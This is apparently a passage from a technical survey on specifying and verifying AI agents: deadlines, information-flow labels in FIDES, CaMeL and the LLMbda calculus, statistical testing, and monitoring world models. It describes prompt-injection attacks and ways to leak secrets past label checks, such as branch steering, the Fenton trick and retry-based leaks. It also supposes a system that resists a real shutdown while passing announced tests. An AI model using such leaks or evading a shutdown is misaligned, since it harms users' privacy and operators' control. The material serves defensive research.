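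The two copies of the assistant can also disagree if each randomly samples its answers from a language model. The public copy may offer a colleague 9 o'clock while the secret copy tells the user that the offer was 11. One remedy is to pass the public copy's offer to the secret copy as an input, which is allowed because public information may flow to the secret level.

Sometimes a user wants to release protected information, such as by telling one colleague that the appointment is with the dentist. Strict secure multi-execution prevents this because the public copy doesn't have the information. *Secure Multi-Execution* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2013) presents a version that allows deliberate releases, known as declassification. Someone still has to decide which releases to allow, and if the assistant's language model decides, a malicious email could cause it to release too much.

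## Replacing a requirement with one that is easier to check

Running a separate copy of an assistant for each level of access takes a lot of computing power, and no monitor can detect that an agent has failed to answer "eventually". Designers therefore often replace a requirement with one from a class that is easier to check. If the new requirement implies the old one, every system that passes is acceptable, though some acceptable systems may fail. If it doesn't, a system can pass and still violate the original requirement. Some popular replacements allow such violations and also reject acceptable systems.

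### Deadlines

Replacing "the assistant eventually answers every request" with "the assistant answers every request within n steps" turns a liveness property into a safety property. The new requirement implies the old one, so any behavior that violates the old one also violates the new one. But the new requirement also rules out answers that take more than n steps, however good they are.

For some systems, requiring an answer eventually is equivalent to requiring one within n steps, if n is large enough. Suppose the assistant and its surroundings have N possible states in the world model, and the assistant is guaranteed to answer every request, even without a fairness assumption. If a request could still be waiting after N steps, the system would have passed through N + 1 states during the wait, so at least one state would have occurred twice. The system could then repeat the steps between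 the two occurrences forever and never answer. This contradicts the guarantee, so every answer must arrive within N steps.

If the proof relies on a fairness assumption, there may be no such bound. A calendar service that eventually responds may take a minute or a year, so for every n, the assistant can meet the reply requirement and still miss the deadline. The designer then needs a stronger assumption, such as "the calendar service responds within a minute", which a monitor can check.

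N is usually far too large to be a useful deadline, but the ranking function from the liveness proof gives a smaller one. The function's value is 3p + s for a request with p others ahead of it and s steps left on the request at the front. If the queue holds at most 20 requests, p is at most 19 and s is at most 3, so every answer arrives within 60 steps. If each step takes at most a minute, the deadline can be one hour. However, the assistant has to turn requests away when the queue is full.

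An engineer who can't bound how long a step takes can measure waiting times instead and set the deadline so that 99.9% of answers meet it. This deadline is a threshold for alarms, not a proven limit on waiting time. With 1,000 requests a day, about one will miss the deadline and raise an alarm even when nothing is wrong.

If the deadline n is too short, the proof fails even for a system that works, and the assistant may give hasty answers to meet it. If n is too long, the alarm comes after the answer has stopped mattering. For example, an assistant with a month to reply can ignore every question about this week's meetings until the week is over without missing its deadline. Enforcing any deadline also requires a fallback answer, because an enforcer can't stop time from passing.

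### Step limits

A fixed limit of N steps, like Davidad's shutdown timer, makes every single-run requirement a safety property. Nothing after step N counts, so the first N steps of any run that breaks the requirement form a bad prefix. But the violation may become certain only at the last step. If an agent has 1,000 steps to book a flight and does nothing for the first 999, it can still book the flight at step 1,000. Monitoring this requirement during the run is therefore no more useful than checking for a booking afterwards. An intermediate deadline, such as "choose a flight by step 400", gives an earlier warning but also forbids runs that choose a flight later and still book it in time.

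Step limits also help with some requirements that compare runs. With a limit of N steps, a privacy requirement that also covers silence becomes a 2-safety requirement, because two N-step prefixes are enough to show that the assistant answers in the dentist run but not in the job-interview run. A limit does not help with requirements that certain runs exist, because even if no run so far has contained a shutdown, the next one might.

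When an agent writes a plan before it acts, "eventually" means "before the plan ends". In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) translate the plan into a finite-state machine and check every path through it before the agent calls any tool. One rule for a security agent is that it must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. They wrote one unsafe plan for each of seven rules, and their checker caught all seven, including one that left a ticket open. The check replaces "the ticket gets resolved" with "every path through the plan calls the tool that resolves it", so it misses cases where the tool fails. It can also reject safe plans, because it assumes a loop may run any number of times.

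### Labels instead of comparisons

Showing that the reason for a busy slot affects the assistant's offer requires comparing two runs. Label tracking replaces the requirement that protected data not affect an output with the requirement that no value labelled as protected reach that output. If runs include the labels, the new requirement is a safety property, because a run violates it once a labelled value reaches the output, whatever happens afterwards.

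Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this idea to agents in a system called FIDES. Each value has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source. The integrity labels protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. FIDES works as follows:

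1. Each tool labels the data it returns, field by field if necessary. In a calendar entry, colleagues could be allowed to read the time but not the reason.
2. A value computed from several others gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.
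3. Everything the language model writes gets the combined label of its whole conversation, because FIDES does not work out which parts the model used. To keep that label from becoming stricter, FIDES stores strictly labelled data in variables and shows the model only their names.
4. The model can pass a variable to a tool unread, ask a second model without tools to process the contents, or open the variable. Opening it adds its label to the conversation.
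5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Costa and colleagues prove that this can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The property requires that if the tool calls from one run are repeated on data that differ only in protected values, the effects an outsider can see stay the same. Because the calls are held fixed, the property doesn't cover why the agent chose them.

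Suppose the scheduling assistant prepares two drafts before it knows the reason for the busy slot. One offers 9 and 11, the other offers only 9, and both are labelled public. The assistant then reads the reason and sends the second draft if the reason is a job interview, and the first otherwise. The check on the message passes because the draft contains nothing from the reason. Explicit secrecy also holds because sending that draft has the same effect whatever the reason is. The colleague can still infer the interview from the choice of draft.

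Costa and colleagues accepted this gap deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after calling a tool that may read a secret.

Attackers can learn confidential information from an agent's choices. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up a mixture of real and invented personal records. The records that an agent refused to delete were the real ones, so its refusals identified them even though it wrote nothing confidential. Their defence, FlowSeal, checks labels outside the agent's conversation and uses a separate model call to compare outgoing content with the protected records. It kept leaks to at most 3.3% of protected items across their tests and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence.

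FIDES does cover the agent's choice of action when it protects against untrusted data, because its rule for consequential actions checks the label of the call itself. If an untrusted web page leads the agent to use a different tool, the call is untrusted and FIDES blocks it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that FIDES misses such cases. On 400 scenarios, the paper's tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928 on F1, which penalises both missed flows and false alarms, and FIDES scored 0.522. But Cai, Wen and colleagues used FIDES to detect links between data sources and actions, on a benchmark they built around the flows NeuroTaint looks for, so the scores don't show whether the FIDES policy would have stopped the actions. To detect influence on a choice, NeuroTaint removes or replaces the suspicious data and checks whether the agent would still have made the call,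 which again requires comparing runs.

### CaMeL and the branch not taken

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, fixes the agent's possible choices in advance. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, when the program needs information from an email or document. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and attaches these records to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the records and allows or denies the call. For example, the tool for changing a password accepts only a password from a trusted source.

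Untrusted data therefore can't add a step to the program but can determine which branch the agent takes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of CaMeL's control-flow guarantee.

CaMeL also tracks some influence through choices. If the program sends an email inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret, the interpreter treats the email as secret and blocks it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show how to get round this with a trick that Fenton described in 1974. Here is a version for the scheduling assistant, in which the variables *a* and *b* both start as "yes" with public labels:

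| Line of the program | The busy slot is a job interview | The busy slot is a dentist's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| If the slot is an interview, set *a* to "no" | *a* becomes "no", with a protected label | *a* stays "yes" and public |
| If *a* is "yes", set *b* to "no" | *b* stays "yes" and public | *b* becomes "no" and stays public |
| If *b* is "yes", message the colleague | The message goes out | No message |

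The message reveals the interview, but the line that sends it depends only on *b*, which is public in both runs. In the interview run, the interpreter skips the second line, so *b* keeps its value, and CaMeL labels only the assignments it executes. The leak depends on what the program would have done in the other run, which the labels from one run don't record.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary code without labels requests a new one from the model. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

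CaMeL has no soundness theorem that rules out such leaks. Its guarantee about control flow can also fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and an attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the instruction as data. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and adds the email to its program. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels.

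### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents, with labels that cover choices as well as content. Its interpreter keeps a label for the current point in the program, so when a secret determines which code runs, everything that code produces gets a protected label. If that code would add a message to a public conversation with the language model, the interpreter stops the program. Relabelling the conversation instead would recreate CaMeL's leak, because the label would change only in runs that reach that code.

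They prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes during the run, and checked the proof with Lean. The theorem makes one exception, since protected data may still affect whether a program finishes. A program that the interpreter stops counts as unfinished. For two inputs that differ only in protected data:

*Half the total difference between the probabilities of their visible outputs is at most the average probability of not finishing.*

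If 10% of runs fail to finish on one input and 30% on the other, the limit is 0.2. If every run finishes, the limit is zero and the visible outputs have the same probabilities.

Sometimes an agent has to act on untrusted data, for example to pay a bill whose details are in a file. A program can then endorse the data, which means relabelling them as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but endorsement can help an attacker who has changed the file.

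### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

The usual benchmark for these systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments and attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
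| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label checks alone made the ordinary agent nearly useless on Slack tasks, because it could do little once it had read anything untrusted. FIDES completed some of the tasks that this agent could not, by hiding data in variables. 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without label checks and none against FIDES with them. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss of usefulness, raising FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

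Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with an agent written in the LLMbda calculus on the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and three attempts at each task, the results were:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
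| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |

The CaMeL rows count fewer attacks because some runs did not finish. The comparison doesn't show that better tracking makes more tasks possible, since the LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could endorse untrusted data. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% when Garby and colleagues removed endorsement. Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent replaced the payment instructions in a file that the user had asked the agent to follow, and labels can't distinguish a false bill from a genuine one. The attack figures overstate the security of all three systems, because about two-thirds of the attacks needed actions that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

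Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without data policies in teams of agents, using five models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded with their separate channels for instructions and data. On a benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

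### Labels that spread too far

Label tracking also blocks harmless outputs. If the assistant's language model reads the reasons for busy slots but they don't affect its offers, the offers still get a protected label. Pandey and colleagues' theorem about monitors that examine one run at a time implies that some false alarms of this kind are unavoidable.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often labels spread needlessly. In calls to language models in open-source programs, 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. The paper's tool, also called Sightline, removes labels by examining attention, the mechanism through which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, small changes to an input can't affect the output unless attention connects the two. But a model gives at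 least a little attention to every input, and an input that gets very little can still decide the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which inputs the model used, and sets its threshold to miss a chosen share of them.

Sightline removed 44–66% of the needless labels, depending on the model, with that share set at 1%. In a test on an agent under attack, with the share set at 5%, it removed half of the needless labels, and a policy based on the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who chooses the inputs has a strong incentive to make them different.

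For programs that are cheap to run several times, secure multi-execution avoids the problem, because it tracks nothing inside the program.

### Averages, coin tosses and off switches

"The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is hyperliveness. "Every response takes at most 0.9 seconds" is a safety property that implies the original requirement. However, it forbids a system that answers 99 requests in 0.1 seconds each and one request in 5 seconds, even though that system's mean response time is 0.149 seconds.

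A limit on the running total is less strict. Suppose the first k responses in a run may take at most 0.9k + 10 seconds in total, for every k. This is still a safety property, and it allows an occasional slow response. The mean over the first k responses is then at most 0.9 + 10/k seconds, which is below one second once k exceeds 100. Shorter runs can have a mean of one second or more, so the replacement works only if runs have more than 100 responses.

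A requirement on an average can't always be replaced with a limit on every case. For example, "the assistant answers 99% of questions correctly" would become "the assistant answers every question correctly", which no current language model could meet.

Generalized noninterference requires that certain runs exist, which makes it hard to prove and easy to break during refinement. Designers can instead require observational determinism, the 2-safety property that runs with the same visible inputs have the same visible outputs. Observational determinism implies generalized noninterference if every protected input can occur with every visible input. In that case, for any two runs, some run combines the protected input of the first with the visible inputs of the second, and by determinism its visible outputs match those of the second.

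The implication fails without that condition. Suppose one colleague writes only when the user has a job interview and another only when the user has a dentist's appointment. Even if the assistant is deterministic, anyone who sees which colleague wrote can infer which of the two the user has.

Taken literally, observational determinism also forbids the random choices a language model makes when it samples words. A designer can allow these choices by treating the random numbers behind them as another visible input, so that the requirement applies only to pairs of runs with the same numbers. The numbers must come from a source that doesn't depend on the protected data.

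"Operators could still shut the system down from any point" is also a hyperliveness requirement. A designer can replace it with "at least once a day, a test of the cut-off halts the system within ten seconds". The replacement is a safety property, because a day without a successful test is a bad prefix. However, it forbids work that can't survive a daily interruption. It also doesn't imply the original requirement, since the cut-off may break an hour after a test and stay broken until the next one.

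A second safety property, "nothing alters the cut-off between tests", narrows this gap. If the cut-off worked at the last test and only alterations can break it, it still works. The reasoning is the same as for an inductive invariant, with the test in place of the starting condition. But parts also wear out, and a system that recognises a test might allow it but resist a real shutdown. Operators should test at unannounced times and use a cut-off that doesn't need the system's cooperation, such as one that disconnects its power.

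The table compares these replacements and adds one for global robustness, which designers often replace with robustness around chosen inputs:

| Original requirement | Replacement | Change of class | Useful behaviour it forbids | Violations it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually answers | Answers within n steps | Liveness to safety | Late answers | None |
| Any single-run requirement | The same requirement, judged at step N | Any single-run class to safety | Work that needs more than N steps | Anything after step N |
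| Protected data make no difference | No labelled value reaches the output, as in FIDES | 2-safety to safety | Outputs from labelled data that had no effect | Leaks through the choice of action |
| Protected data make no difference | Labels that also cover choices, as in the LLMbda calculus | 2-safety to safety | The same, and harmless public actions that follow a choice based on a secret | Leaks through whether the program finishes |
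| Mean response time below a limit | Every response below the limit | Hyperliveness to safety | Occasional slow responses | None |
| Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism | Hyperliveness to 2-safety | Harmless random choices | Visible inputs that reveal protected ones |
| Could always be shut down | Regular successful tests of a cut-off | Hyperliveness to safety | Work that can't survive interruptions | Failures between tests |
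| Global robustness | Robustness around chosen inputs with stated answers | 2-safety to safety | Consistent answers that differ from the stated ones | Inconsistent answers to other inputs |

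## Requirements on systems that behave randomly

A language model gives every next word a probability and samples one, so the same request can produce different answers. The set of runs a system can produce shows which answers are possible, but not how often each occurs. Some information leaks can be detected only from these frequencies, and a limit on risk restricts how often harm may occur.

### Same offers, different odds

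Suppose the scheduling assistant offers a colleague either 9 o'clock alone or both 9 and 11, with these probabilities:

| Reason for the busy slot | Both slots | Only 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist's appointment | 90% | 10% |
| Job interview | 10% | 90% |

The assistant meets generalized noninterference because either offer is possible for either reason, but it still leaks information about the reason. If a colleague thinks the two reasons equally likely and is then offered only 9 o'clock, the probability that the reason is a job interview rises from 50% to 90%. An assistant that chooses its offer by tossing a fair coin leaks nothing, yet it has the same four runs, so no requirement on the set of runs alone can distinguish the two assistants.

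Observational determinism is too strict, because it also forbids the fair coin. Even the version that treats the assistant's random numbers as a visible input forbids some harmless systems. Suppose the assistant draws a number between 0 and 1. Before a dentist's appointment, it offers both slots if the number is below 0.5. Before an interview, it offers both if the number is 0.5 or more. For any number, the offer depends on the reason. But a colleague who can't see the number learns nothing about the reason from the offer, since each offer has a 50% probability in both cases. Encryption relies on the same effect. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a standard under which every ciphertext must be equally likely whatever the message, even though anyone with the key can tell the messages apart.

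The requirement that fits compares probabilities. For the same free slots and the same message from the colleague:

*For all reasons r and r′ and every offer o, P(o | r) = P(o | r′).*

For agents in general, o is whatever the agent discloses, and r and r′ are two versions of the context it is not allowed to use. If the agent discloses several things, o has to be the whole sequence. Suppose the assistant picks one of two slots at random on Monday. When the colleague asks again on Tuesday, the assistant repeats Monday's choice if the reason is an interview and picks at random again otherwise. Each day's offer, taken alone, is equally likely to be either slot whatever the reason, but two different offers rule out the interview.

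Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement probabilistic noninterference. They fit it into their classification by including the probability of each step in the run. If the system has finitely many states, a finite set of prefixes can show that the probability of an offer differs between two reasons, so the requirement is hypersafety. If it has infinitely many states, showing a violation may take infinitely many prefixes, and the requirement can be neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

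This helps only people who can read the probabilities, since everyone else has only samples. The developer of a language model can read them, because the model computes a probability for each word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. But if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of an offer is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have written, and there are too many to add up.

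### How many runs a test needs

If every offer is possible for every reason, no finite sample can settle whether the probabilities are equal. Suppose ten dentist runs all produce both slots and ten interview runs all produce only 9. This is strong evidence of a leak, but if a fair coin decided each offer, the same twenty results would still occur about once in a million attempts. Equal results don't settle the question either, as Pandey and colleagues found for random agents. Xu proved that equality of distributions is not k-safety for any finite k. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, had shown the same much earlier for the question of which of two programs leaks more. Self-composition therefore does not apply to either question.

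A tester therefore has to accept some errors and choose how many. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose the assistant offers both slots in 50% of dentist runs and 55% of interview runs. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the standard formula gives the number of runs for each reason:

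*n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,565*

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the two error rates, and 0.525 is the average of 50% and 55%. The test needs 3,130 runs in total and will still miss a leak of this size one time in five.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. Fewer than ten runs per reason are enough to distinguish 90% from 10%, but distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 per reason. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

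The formula assumes a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks the results after every run and stops as soon as the difference is significant will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. Testing many hidden reasons separately has a similar effect, since 20 such tests will produce one false alarm on average even if the assistant leaks nothing.

A test that finds no difference supports only a weaker requirement, such as "the rates differ by at most five percentage points". Whether that is good enough depends on how many requests the observer can make. A colleague who asks for three meetings a year can learn little from a five-point difference, but someone who can send the assistant thousands of requests about the same busy slot can detect it just as the tester would.

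### A limit on the probability of harm

Where nobody can prove that a system never causes harm, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability that it does. "The probability of harm is at most e" is a requirement on the whole system, and if e is above 0, no single run can refute it. If e is 1%, for example, one harmful run may be the one in a hundred that the requirement allows. Even a thousand harmful runs in a row would not refute the requirement, though they would be overwhelming evidence that the system violates it. If e is 0 and harm is always evident from some finite prefix of a run, one harmful run does refute the requirement, which is then the ordinary safety property "no harm ever".

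The class again depends on whether each run is recorded with its probability. Clarkson and Schneider discuss the requirement that a secret-sharing system refresh its shares on time with high probability. They classify it as hyperliveness, like a limit on mean response time. On the same reading, a limit on the probability of harm is hyperliveness, because the system may have enough unobserved harmless runs to keep that probability within the limit.

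If the probabilities are part of the runs, the limit becomes hypersafety. Suppose e is 1%, and three separate harmful prefixes have probabilities of 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Their total, 1.2%, violates the limit whatever the other runs contain. No fixed number of prefixes is always enough to show a violation, because a system can spread the same total risk over any number of rare failures. A program that analyses a world model can add up these probabilities because they are part of the model.

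To test a requirement on a system that behaves randomly, a tester has to count runs. If the system causes harm in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs are harmless, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 80 harmless trials in Pandey and colleagues' audit therefore ruled out only rates above 3.7%. At the same confidence level, ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million runs, all of them harmless.

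If some runs are harmful, the tester can estimate the rate. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a standard inequality for this. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take this many runs:

*ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)*

About 18,450 runs are enough to estimate the probability that a system meets a requirement to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Perez and colleagues consider a second source of error for requirements on infinite runs, since a tester has to cut every run short and may misjudge how it would have continued.

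Any limit on the probability of harm needs a time horizon. Suppose the risk of a failure is one in a million at each step, whatever has happened before:

| Length of the run | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 99.9% |
| 1 million steps | 37% |
| 10 million steps | 0.005% |
| Endless | 0 |

If a system runs forever with a constant, nonzero risk of failure per step, it is certain to fail eventually, however small that risk is. It therefore breaks any limit on total risk below 100%. A system can meet such a limit if its run ends, as it does under Davidad's shutdown timer. An agent that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days, and to keep its total risk below 1% over those steps, the risk per step must be at most about one in 100 million. A system that runs forever can also meet the limit if its risk falls fast enough. For example, if the risk is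 0.5% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 1%.

### Grades instead of pass and fail

A requirement can also grade each run on a scale. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety and liveness to such requirements. A requirement of this kind is safe if every false claim that a run's grade is at least some value v can be refuted from some finite prefix of the run. It is live if, for every run graded below the best possible value, at least one false claim of this form can't be refuted from any finite prefix.

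Response times show the difference, with shorter times counting as better. A grade equal to the slowest response time in the run is safe. If the claim "no response takes more than ten minutes" is false, some request waits longer than that, and the claim is refuted at that moment. A grade equal to the long-run average is not safe. Even after a thousand answers that took an hour each, the assistant could answer everything instantly from then on, and the average would fall towards zero. No prefix can therefore refute the claim "the average is below one minute", and no prefix can refute "the average is above one hour" either.

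Every grade splits into a safe part and a live part, and the run receives the worse of the two. Suppose a run's penalty is its average response time, or infinity if any response takes more than an hour. The safe part is zero until a response takes more than an hour, and infinity from then on. The live part is the average response time if no response takes that long, and zero otherwise. A monitor can handle the safe part in the usual way but can only keep a running score for the live part.

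Grades are easier to monitor if later events count for less. Suppose each day's penalty has a maximum and counts 10% less than the day before. Penalties after day 100 then make up less than 0.003% of the largest possible total, so a monitor can calculate the final grade almost exactly by then. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if prefixes are enough to refute false lower and upper bounds on the grade, up to a fixed error, a monitor with finitely many states can track the grade as precisely as its designer wants.

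### Which goals an agent can learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know. The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The developer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. In every environment, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must find a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. It must do this within a number of steps that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities.

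Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a goal in temporal logic allows this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run meets the goal. "Reach the exit within 100 steps" satisfies this condition, but "eventually reach the exit" and "never fall into the pit" do not, although the last is a safety property. A bad prefix shows that a run has failed, but an agent that has not yet fallen into the pit may have learned nothing about how to avoid it.

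The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent begins at the same spot and has two actions. One leads to the exit with probability p, the other leads to the pit with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action does which. Until the agent has left the spot at least once, it can only guess, and the probability that it has left within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Any method that works in both environments therefore needs at least this many steps:

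*log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)*

With δ at 5%, that is about 2,300 steps if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms and found that they needed more steps as p fell.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers all environments at once, so a developer who knows something about the environment can still get one. Perez and colleagues showed that it is enough to know a time T by which a run's long-term behaviour is clear, meaning that with probability at least 1 − ε the run has entered a group of states it can never leave and visited each of them twice. The number of samples the learner needs then grows only polynomially with T and the size of the environment.

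If the developer knows only the smallest nonzero probability of any transition, a formula in the same paper gives an upper limit on T, but this limit can be too large to be useful. For ten states, a smallest probability of 10% and ε of 5%, it is about 740 billion steps, though the true T may be far smaller.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume a known lower limit on the smallest probability. They bound how far the agent's chance of success has been below the best possible, averaged over all the episodes so far. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many episodes. A developer can stop training once the bound is small enough.

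Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, assume no such knowledge. Their algorithm for goals of the form "eventually reach the exit" works in stages. At stage k it guesses that the smallest probability is 1/2ᵏ and sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so a policy within that error of the best must be optimal. The chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

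From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but nobody can tell when that stage has arrived. This guarantee of eventual optimality is itself a liveness property of the training process, and it doesn't help a developer who must decide by a given date whether to deploy the agent.

Another option is to change the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers goals for which a long enough prefix of a run determines the value to within any chosen error. Discounted rewards are the familiar example, but they can change which policy is best. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value with each step. A route that always reaches the exit after 500 steps is then worth 0.7% of the full reward, while a gamble with a 1% chance of reaching it after ten steps is worth 0.9%, so the agent prefers the gamble. Palasamudram and colleagues cite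 a proof that no translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem in general.

Trial and error is an unreliable way to prevent rare disasters. If a tool wipes the calendar once in a million uses, an agent will probably never see this happen in training. A developer who knows about the danger can block the tool with an enforcer, which doesn't have to learn anything.

### Checking the world model against reality

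A probability computed from a world model is only as accurate as the model, which is the critics' main complaint about guaranteed-safe AI. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) propose testing the model while the system runs. ("Alignment" here means agreement between a model and reality, not between an AI system and human values.) Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor then scores this forecast against what happens and keeps an average of the scores.

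One of the scores they use is the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the outcome happened, or 0 if it didn't. It then squares the differences and adds them up, so lower scores are better. For example, the world model might give the calendar service a 90% chance of responding. If the service responds, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.

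The monitor reports a range for the true average score. With a probability the operator chooses, such as 95%, the range contains the true average at every step of the run, however long the run lasts. The operator can therefore check the range after every step and act on it at any time. Doing the same with an ordinary significance test would invalidate its result.

A score is hard to interpret by itself, because some systems are harder to predict than others. The model's average score will be 0.18 if the service really does respond 90% of the time, but even a perfect model scores 0.5 if the service responds at random half the time. A second version of the monitor therefore compares two models on the same events and reports which one predicts better.

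Henzinger and colleagues tested this version on eight standard probabilistic systems. They damaged a correct model of each and had the monitor compare the two models for up to 1,000 steps. When they had made likely transitions unlikely and vice versa, the monitor recognised the damaged model as worse after 29 to 52 steps on average. When they had only added some noise to the probabilities, it took 71 to 105 steps on five systems and reached no decision on the other three. In practice nobody has a correct model to compare with, but the operator can use a cruder model that people already trust.

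Some wrong predictions matter more than others. Suppose a proof relies on the system never leaving a certain group of safe states once it has entered. A single move out of the group invalidates the proof, but an unexpected move between two states inside it does not. A third version of the monitor lets the operator give more weight to moves out of the group. In a small example of this kind, it detected the faulty model sooner than the unweighted version did.

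The method requires the monitor to observe the full state of the system, which is realistic for an outbox and much less so for a hospital or a city. It also requires the model to give one forecast at each step, whereas a cautious world model may be designed to give a range of probabilities. A good record shows only that the model has predicted well so far, in the situations that have come up. If the model leaves out a failure that happens once in a million steps, a run of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of not containing it. Extra weight doesn't help with such a failure, because the monitor can only weigh transitions that happen.
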